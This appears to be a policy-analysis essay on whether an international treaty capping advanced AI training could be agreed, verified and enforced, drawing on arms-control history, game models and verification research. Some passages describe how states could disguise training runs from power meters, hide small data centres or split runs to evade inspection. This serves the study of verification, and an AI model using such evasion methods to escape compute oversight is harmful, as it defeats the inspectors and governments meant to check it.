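Keohane's 1984 book *After Hegemony* explains why states would build institutions instead of relying on retaliation alone. Negotiating each agreement from scratch takes a lot of effort, governments know little about one another's conduct, and a broken promise on one issue may go unpunished if nobody connects it with others. A standing institution makes bargaining easier, gathers information and links issues, so that breaking one promise can damage a government's reputation on many of them. Keohane was writing mainly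 about trade, money and oil, and about countries that were mostly allied with the United States, so applying his argument to limits on a rival's most valuable technology goes well beyond his evidence.

Realists tell states to plan for the worst because they cannot know what others intend. Keohane and Martin reply that, if so, better information should allow less costly policies, and that supplying information is what institutions do best. They also note that Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably grow weaker. By 1995 both were taking in new members. This is fair evidence that institutions can outlast the balance of power that produced them, but weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals, because NATO members are on the same side.

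A good record of treaty compliance can also be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply so often because their treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. In the first row of the table, where T barely exceeds R, almost any government will comply, so compliance there does not show what a government would do in the third row. They also argued that deep agreements, which require large changes in behaviour, need stronger enforcement.

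In 1998 Fearon identified a difficulty within the institutionalist model. States have to agree on a deal before they can keep it, and they may want different deals. Suppose they can choose between two limits. The first gives the United States 4 a year and China 2, and the second gives them the reverse. Until they agree, each gets 1 a year. If any deal will end four years from now, China gets 8 by accepting the worse terms at once. If it held out for three years and then got its way, it would get 3 + 4 = 7, so it should accept. If any deal will end twenty years from now, accepting gives China 40, while holding out for three years and then getting its way gives it 3 + 17 × 4 = 71. The United States faces the same choice in reverse, so both may hold out, and the race continues while they do.

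Of the three factors in perceived feasibility, a long future therefore raises the chance of enforcement but may lower the chance of agreement. A compute threshold is the sort of term states would hold out over, because any level would favour the country with more models already above it. Keohane and Martin agree that disputes like this can block a deal even when nobody fears cheating. They think institutions help by making one possible deal the obvious choice, although they are thinking more of complex bargains among many states than of a contest between two.

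### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical case to a limit on advanced AI is the American attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

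Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. That December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which never accepted it and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

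The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but they could not agree on who should act first. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If Washington had then declared the controls inadequate, it would have kept its monopoly. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check what was happening inside the closed Soviet Union. Whoever acted first would have had to rely on the other's promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

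Realists see the plan's failure as close to inevitable. The plan would have locked in an American advantage in knowledge, because scientists who had built a bomb could build another. Stalin already had a bomb programme and would not accept a permanent second place in the most important weapon of the age. On this reading, better drafting would not have helped, because the obstacle was the distribution of power.

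Institutionalists can attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to its terms. The plan demanded everything at once from two governments that had no record of keeping arms agreements with each other and no way to check compliance from a distance. It could have moved in small matched steps, with one side opening some facilities as the other dismantled some bombs, so that neither risked much by trusting the other. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought Moscow would read this as a threat.

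Later agreements between the two countries partly support each school. From 1963 they signed a series of narrower agreements, beginning with a ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1972 they capped their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. This supports institutionalists, because the agreements came once information had improved. Realists can reply that the balance of power had changed first. By then each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so a little cheating offered much less advantage than in 1946. The 1972 cap also left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, as Downs and his colleagues would have expected of a limit that two rivals found easy to keep.

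The Baruch Plan is good evidence against asking rivals for a complete settlement while one of them has a monopoly, but it is weak evidence about smaller agreements. It also does not show whether inspection or enforcement would have worked, because no agreement was ever reached. Doubts about inspection and enforcement were a major reason for that failure.

*AI Governance*, a 2022 handbook chapter by Dafoe, lists several reasons AI may be harder to control than the bomb was. Dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate from beneficial ones, AI is worth far more to the civilian economy, more countries and companies can develop it, and its risks are harder to understand. The most important difference for the repeated game may be that a nuclear power gains little from its 300th warhead, while further progress in AI may stay valuable for a long time. So T in the formula may not fall for AI as it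 did for the bomb once both sides had enough.

### The same quarrel over AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are near the pessimistic extreme. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they put the likelihood that any treaty would really limit advanced AI work in autocratic countries at "essentially zero".

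Dodge and Hochberg's main claim is that China wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This claims more certainty than Mearsheimer's realism allows, since he holds that states cannot be sure what a rival intends. Realism also applies to both sides, so an official in Beijing could reason the same way about Washington. That official might worry less about secret American violations than about open withdrawal. In 2002 the United States lawfully left the treaty limiting missile defences, under a different president from the one who had signed it. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that American law makes secret cheating difficult, Beijing should find American promises more believable for as long as the United States remains in the treaty.

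They also argue that China, being behind in AI models and chips, gains by slowing everyone else down. But in the repeated game, a country that is behind does badly in an open race, so it has more to lose if a treaty collapses. For example, if T is 5 and R is 3 for both countries, and an open race is worth 2 to the United States and 0.5 to China, then China keeps the limit when its weight on the future is at least 2/4.5, or about 0.44, while the United States needs at least 2/3, or about 0.67. Retaliation therefore restrains the leader less. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that secret cheating would be worth much more to China, because it could overtake the United States while it had stopped. If T were 20 for China, its threshold would rise to about 0.87. Their argument that China is behind therefore supports their conclusion only if China could cheat on a large scale without anyone noticing.

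The article calls meaningful verification of an adversary "almost impossible" because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, leaving nothing for an inspector to count. The article states that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part containing this passage, with human editing. The example concerns how people use a model after it exists. A limit on training would apply earlier, to the large data centres that produce the model, so the example doesn't show that inspectors couldn't check such a limit. The article also claims that computing power can't be inspected or capped, but supports this mainly by describing how smugglers and cloud services get round American export controls. China has not agreed to those controls, and its government has no duty to help enforce them. The evasion shows that chips are hard to track without cooperation, which is a serious problem for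 a treaty, though a treaty could at least require both governments to account for them.

Their historical examples are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. By their own account, other governments knew what Germany was doing and lacked the will to stop it. Versailles therefore illustrates a failure of enforcement, and suggests that states can detect large violations. They omit a stronger example from the Soviet record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and ran a huge secret programme for years afterwards. Institutionalists could blame the lack of verification, but realists could answer that states left out inspection because they would not accept it.

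Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny China chips, software and talent, and move as fast as it can. Jervis would recognise the problem that each step they think makes the United States safer also gives Beijing another reason to think it must not come second.

Optimists begin by asking what exactly prevents cooperation. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that the heads of four leading AI developers, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all say that AI poses a huge risk. She doubts that such capable people would fail if they jointly decided to pause and tried to win over everyone else they needed. She also asks whether reason or incentives really couldn't move China's leader, Xi Jinping, and whether the four have nothing he wants. These questions are useful because people often say "China would never agree" without giving an argument.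 A realist's best answer is that reaching or persuading Xi is less difficult than making promises that hold. The four men cannot bind the American government, and neither they nor Xi can bind their successors. Grace's short post doesn't address this commitment problem, though negotiators can sometimes reduce it, for instance by moving in small steps. It is still fair of her to ask pessimists which obstacle they mean.

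Treaty advocates also object that nobody knows what China would refuse until someone makes it an offer. Governments commonly start trade talks with a shared aim and discover each other's limits along the way, and a concession on one subject can secure agreement on another. Advocates therefore think critics are wrong to demand a finished text before talks begin. They say the pandemic treaty that World Health Organization members negotiated after COVID-19 was weak because governments never agreed on its purpose, whereas nuclear treaties accumulated over decades around the shared aim of avoiding nuclear war. This argument works well against critics who reject a treaty because its details are missing, but less well against realists. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union professed the same aim and still failed to agree on the order of the steps. The useful nuclear treaties also took years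 to arrive, and an agreement on AI might not have that long.

Other optimists look for areas where realist worries apply least. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, collect cases in which rivals worked together on sensitive technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too. Later the two countries jointly tested methods for verifying limits on nuclear explosions, and American and Russian agencies share a space station.

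Bucknall and colleagues then list four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to commit sabotage. The second danger is the concern about relative gains that Grieco described. Bucknall and colleagues judge that researching verification methods and writing shared safety procedures carry less of these risks than sharing computing facilities or testing models jointly. A method for proving how much computation a training run used, for example, probably doesn't help anyone build a better model. But a rival might hide a flaw in a jointly built verification device and use it later to fake compliance. They suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

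They have, in effect, accepted the realist account of what rivals fear and looked for projects that rivals could pursue despite those fears. Downs and his colleagues would reply that such projects are easy because they require so little, and joint research is indeed no evidence that either country would accept a cap. Such research is still valuable because a verification device that both rivals had built and trusted would answer doubts like Daniel's.

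Dafoe takes something from each school. Much like Mearsheimer, he describes great powers as having no authority above them and force as their last resort. In a simple model he borrows, two rivals keep raising the risk of war until one gives way. Under that model, a leader who valued winning the AI race as highly as he feared nuclear war would accept up to a one in three chance of that war. Yet Dafoe's remedies are institutionalist: shared standards, neutral bodies that judge compliance, and perhaps eventually an authority with powers like those proposed in 1946. He warns that each side would need to see enough to be reassured without exposing what it needs for its own defence. He thinks building global institutions strong enough for the task would be an unprecedented challenge, but that the world may need them anyway.

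Jervis later argued in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that the schools disagree less about how much conflict there is than about how much of it is unnecessary. If the United States and China are racing mainly because each fears what the other will do with a lead, some of the race is unnecessary, and inspection and practice at cooperating could reduce it. If they are racing because they want incompatible world orders, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, better information would only confirm each side's suspicions. Incompatible aims still leave room for some limits. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted different world orders in 1972, but they agreed to cap missile defences because neither could see a way to win the race to build them.

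## Can compliance with AI limits be verified?

Ruth gave a 0.7 chance that states could verify their treaty once they had signed it, and Daniel gave 0.2. The treaty would require developers to declare any training run above a compute threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared runs are what their operators claim, and confirming that nobody is carrying out large runs in secret. The study is a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared.

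Computation is easier to check than software or data because it needs machines. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite earlier research describing it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Advanced chips need buildings and electricity, only a few companies can make them, and anyone who knows how many chips ran for how long can estimate how many calculations they performed. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, and a US executive order that President Trump later revoked set one at 10²⁶. Proposals for international treaties generally use lower thresholds.

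### Inside a known data centre

An inspector could begin by counting chips and working out what they could have done. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 advanced chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. In 30 days they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵. If the operator's records account for only 1.2 × 10²⁵, the missing 0.8 × 10²⁵ is nearly enough for a secret run at the European threshold. The operator might reply that the chips sat idle, so the inspector needs independent evidence of what they were doing. Some kinds of evidence are available now and others are still research:

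| Evidence | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | What hardware a site contains | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Power meters | Whether chips are training a model | Tested in simulations |
| Records of data traffic | Whether declared work matches the data that went in and out | Research |
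| Chips that certify their own use | Which programs ran | Related security features exist, but none that rival states could both trust |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection "currently deployable" but notes that visits can't provide continuous monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the strongest case that simple methods would be enough. Inspectors would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them, examine the machines and direct AI agents to search company data for violations. An unapproved training run would then be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of an air-traffic controller. The argument is convincing for a company whose government wants it to comply. However, a government that had ordered the violation itself could influence which staff and records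 the inspectors saw, and inspectors could only monitor the sites they knew about.

Monitoring power use with meters depends less on the operator's honesty. In most large training runs, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use has a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be only running finished models for users. It caught at least 96 per cent of the training runs that operators made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using a meter that took only two readings a second.

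Kimpson and his co-authors then tried eight ways of disguising a run, and seven of them failed. The strongest version of the eighth hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant that the operator needed roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model. Longer runs would give inspectors more chances to detect training, though a disguise that evaded detection one day might well do so the next.

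The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent, but inspectors testing 200 innocent data centres daily would still get a false alarm about every five days. Trials in real data centres could show whether the detector works as well as it does in simulation, but not how many false alarms two suspicious governments would tolerate.

Inspectors could also check an operator's records against the data that entered and left its data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing this traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world and turning it into timestamped hashes, which are short codes that change if the data change but do not reveal their contents. If inspectors later asked about a particular week, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched that week's hashes. The operator could not easily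 rewrite its records, and inspectors would not need a readable copy of its models. The method covers only sites where inspectors have installed the equipment.

A more ambitious idea is for chips to keep a protected record of the programs they run and certify it cryptographically. Many chips already have related security features, such as checks on their startup software. But Baker and his co-authors find unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. China, for example, would have to trust reports from chips designed in the United States. States might also have to replace insecure chips already in use.

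Baker and his co-authors describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But a state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing. If those two failed, the other four would miss one violation in 16.

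Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, and think states could eventually become confident in verification. They also expect that violators will be able to evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their work supports a moderately high estimate of how feasible verification is for a treaty that starts in several years, and a lower estimate for one that starts now.

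### Hidden sites and falling thresholds

Meters and traffic records cannot verify compliance at sites that inspectors haven't found. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden capacity as the part of verification most likely to become impossible as thresholds fall. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sites that nobody tries to conceal remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but if a state tries to hide them, inspectors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, but one with 10,000 would draw no more than some factories do.

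How much this matters depends on the threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second for each chip, hidden sites would need the following times to reach it:

| Threshold | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |

A small hidden site would need most of a year to reach a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies time to find it. If the threshold were 10²⁴, the site would have to stay hidden for only about three days.

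As algorithms improve, treaties move towards the bottom of the table, because training a model of a given ability takes less computation. If the computation needed fell by two thirds every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ calculations would take about 10²⁵ after two years, and the threshold would have to fall by the same factor to keep covering it. Scholefield and colleagues report that some experts want to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The strongest technical argument against verification is that, as thresholds fall, inspectors with the same tools would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

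Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, adds two difficulties. A developer can improve a finished model by letting it use more computation to reason for longer about each question. This needs no new training run, so a training threshold or a meter that looks for training would miss it. Developers could also split one run across several companies or countries, and inspectors would then have to recognise the parts and add them up. A treaty could count all large-scale computation, including the use of finished models, but it would then have to monitor far more ordinary business.

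The concentrated supply of chips is the best answer to the worry about hidden sites. According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), the total capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022. At that rate capacity quadruples every year, so about three quarters of next year's capacity will come from chips that haven't been made yet. If states registered each new chip at the factory, they would soon know where most of the world's capacity was. But enough unregistered chips may already exist to fill a hidden site, because the number it needs doesn't grow with the world's total.

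### What else inspectors would learn

Even with perfect instruments, states might refuse to be inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is only part of why states seldom agree to hold fewer weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. A state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go everywhere, but states often refuse because the inspectors would also learn how to attack them.

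In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. The deal must meet a transparency requirement, meaning that monitoring is good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out a small discount for the delay between periods, the requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one short period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater can lose if exposed. G is what the cheater gains by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. Cheating is exposed if it succeeds or monitoring catches it, so the left side is the expected loss from cheating. The right side is the expected gain.

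If λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1, τ must be at least 0.39, so fairly imperfect monitoring is good enough. If G doubles to 200, τ must be at least 0.94. Someone who expects a secret AI project to produce an enormous advantage should therefore demand much better inspection than someone who expects a modest one, even if they agree about how good the inspectors are.

The deal must also meet a security requirement, which sets an upper limit on τ. As inspectors see more, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, until it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If the limit is 0.6, the first deal in the example is possible and the second is not. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

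Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections needed for limits on land and air forces, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

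In the third case, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1980s over medium-range missiles, which sat on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides eventually agreed to more limited inspections, including a sensor at the exit of a missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The resulting 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated this whole class of land-based missiles.

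The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman chose to study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but not all of that spending can be attributed to the conflict between transparency and security, because the races had other causes too. Coe and Vaynman show that the conflict arose in very different settings and affected which deals states made, though they did not examine every failed negotiation. They suggest that it eases when a trusted third party does the monitoring, when states can observe more from outside each other's borders, or when the societies involved are more open. The last condition is unlikely to hold for an agreement with China.

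### Between missile silos and biotechnology

The severity of the conflict depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses 29 case studies to compare 24 military technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely integrated.

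| Technology | Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Inspections of civilian sites |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban without an inspection regime |

Limits on missiles were once hard to verify. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade both sides were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch sites. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1972 agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had become easier to recognise.

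Biotechnology belongs to what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread. The other technologies there are cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and space systems after 1970. The only agreement they found in the zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban that the Soviet Union broke. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. He adds that attempts to create an inspection regime also failed because governments disagreed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

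Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the challenge of controlling it "insurmountable". They are thinking mainly of military AI systems, which inspectors could distinguish from civilian ones only by examining their inner workings. A compute threshold avoids that problem. Their data also exclude technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so none of their cases involves counting chips. Their forecast is a reasonable warning about banning military AI, but it is much weaker evidence about limiting large training runs.

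Daley places the data centres that train advanced models somewhere between silos and biotechnology. They are large, use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply chain. But one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks its chips and network could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how a company trains its best models. States might reduce this problem by requiring large training runs to use separate data centres that do no military work. That would do for AI roughly what silos did for missiles, although it would be expensive, and companies would still have trade secrets to protect.

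Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A rule against attacking hospitals with AI, for example, would not require inspecting models. But they acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack but not if the first violation could be a catastrophe.

### How much doubt is tolerable?

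In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they disagreed about other matters too. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

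If there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret nuclear test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Better seismographs could cut the number of unexplained tremors, and inspectors could visit the most suspicious sites first. But a president could not learn from seismographs whether a 14 per cent chance of exposure would deter Moscow when a 6 per cent chance would not, or how much risk he should accept.

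The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley uses, concludes that politicians decide what counts as "adequate" verification. Scientists can rule out some positions by measuring what instruments miss and how difficult evasion would be, but people choose among the rest. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, both sides had real scientific support. Opponents emphasised that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, while supporters emphasised how difficult this would be and what would happen if the Soviet Union were caught.

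Daley thinks AI will make this argument circular. He considers a US-China agreement much like Ruth's treaty. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to those doubts and demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first country more afraid of espionage. AI speeds up the cycle because the systems that find violations in monitoring data can also extract secrets from the same data. A series of seemingly harmless reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had better tools to analyse them.

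Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The factory sensor in the INF Treaty worked roughly like this. For AI, a sealed power meter could report only whether it had detected undeclared training and withhold the readings, which might reveal how the model was trained. Daley says recent research has reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but whether filtering would work against a determined state remains conjecture. He also wants both sides to test possible evasions together before they negotiate, so that opponents find it harder to raise new technical doubts whenever agreement is near. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

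Filtering seems the most promising response to Coe and Vaynman's problem, since it would let inspectors detect more without learning more secrets. Governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Filtering also protects only information that passes through the official monitoring system, so spies would continue to collect the rest.

### Anthropic's conditions

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out what it would need in order to slow down. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably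 did so too. It already had a commercial reason not to stop alone, so the offer requires little of it until a verification system exists, though it also promised to help research one.

Anthropic considers it possible in principle to verify compliance with AI limits, but harder than for other technologies, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", their ingredients have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic gives no measurements for the comparison with silos, but the estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* support it for concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also suggest that larger sites would be hard to hide. Anthropic notes that earlier verification systems, such as the INF Treaty's, took decades to build.

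Goldstein accepts these difficulties and thinks Anthropic understated the obstacles. Besides the shortage of time and the need to cover every serious developer and the chip supply chain, he objects that Anthropic never mentions China, which he thinks is unlikely to join. He still considers a collective effort worth attempting. His point about China matters for Ruth's estimate of agreement, but not for whether inspectors could check compliance with a treaty that China had signed. Research can address much of the rest. Researchers can test how well meters work, use chip records to find how many chips are missing, and roughly measure how quickly algorithms are improving.

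Anthropic's requirement that each developer can "verify" the others does not specify how sure they must be. Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree that inspectors would catch 80 per cent of large secret training runs in time to respond. Ruth considers the treaty verifiable because she would accept 70 per cent. Daniel wants 95 per cent because he thinks a single missed run could give China a decisive advantage. Better meters that raised the figure to 90 per cent would reassure Ruth further but leave Daniel opposed. He expects cheating to bring a larger gain than Ruth expects (a larger G, in Coe and Vaynman's terms). Evidence that rivals could quickly catch up with a cheater might therefore do more to change his mind than better meters.

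## Could an agreement on AI be enforced?

Ruth and Daniel each gave a 0.8 chance that governments could enforce their treaty if they could verify compliance. Inspectors can report a secret training run but can't stop it, so someone who trusts the inspectors completely can still expect enforcement to fail. Governments may see the cheating and decide that punishing it would do them too much harm. Or they may agree to act and find that the cheater already has what it wanted.

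In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to advanced AI development, David Abecassis distinguishes two ways to deter cheating. Deterrence by denial makes the forbidden act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion won't succeed. Deterrence by punishment makes the offender worse off even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions can. Punishment works only while the offender is weak enough to punish. If a secret AI model gave China a modest lead, slow sanctions might still outweigh the gain. If it gave China a decisive advantage, nobody could punish China afterwards, so only denial would help.

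### The breakout race

Denial has to happen quickly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI publication, define breakout time as how long an actor would need to carry out a prohibited activity. For a forbidden AI model, the clock should run until the cheater has finished the model and copied it. Before then, wrecking the data centre sets the project back. Afterwards, the cheater can run a copy somewhere else. Denial therefore works only if:

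detection time + response time < time to finish and copy the model

Take an illustrative case. At the rates used earlier, a hidden site with 100,000 advanced chips needs 29 days to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and a site with 10,000 needs 290. Suppose testing and copying the model takes 11 more days, so the cheater needs 40 days at the large site or 301 at the small one. The other side has three possible responses:

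| Response | Days to find and confirm | Days to decide | Days to take effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 30 | 15 | 180 | 225 |
| Cyberattack on the site | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Cyberattack approved in advance | 30 | 0 | 5 | 35 |

Only the attack that leaders approved in advance would stop the large site in time, even though the inspectors are equally good in every row. All three responses would stop the small site in time. But small sites are harder to find, and if finding this one took 120 days, sanctions would take 315 days, which is two weeks too long.

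Governments can also slow breakout. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A cheater would then have to rebuild its capacity before it could train anything. This would be a major sacrifice, because the same data centres also do lawful work.

### Returning to the race

The simplest penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops complying too. Such retaliation sustains cooperation in repeated games, and Anthropic relies on it in offering to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. This penalty requires no court or new powers. The main objection is that the side that kept to the agreement restarts from behind.

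How much that matters depends on who cheats. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow so closely. If China cheated, it would have to close that gap before it could pull ahead, which would give the United States extra time to respond. China would get no extra time if the United States cheated, because the United States is already ahead. Withdrawal therefore protects the United States better than it protects China, so Beijing has good reason to ask for stronger protection.

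Nuclear retaliation deters because it can still happen after a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with the race to AGI. In its simple model, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than:

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 for an attack to be worthwhile. The paper assumes that the winner of an AGI race dominates everyone else completely, so no one can retaliate against it.

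Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), think countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back even at a rival with far better AI. If so, the loser of an AI race could still punish the winner, but only by threatening nuclear war.

### Export controls and sanctions

The United States could also punish China by refusing to sell it chips. A cut-off hurts more the longer it lasts. If the world's AI computing capacity quadruples every year, a country that could neither buy nor make new chips would see its share of that capacity fall to 89 per cent of its original level after a month and 25 per cent after a year. This would be a severe penalty in a long rivalry but would hardly affect a training run that takes 29 days.

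Cutting off rented computing power works faster, because the chips are in someone else's data centre. After Washington stopped Chinese companies from using advanced American chips overseas, Hong Kong's index of technology shares fell 13 per cent in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. The fall reflects the losses investors expect, which may differ from how much AI research has slowed. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls were slowing Chinese progress within weeks.

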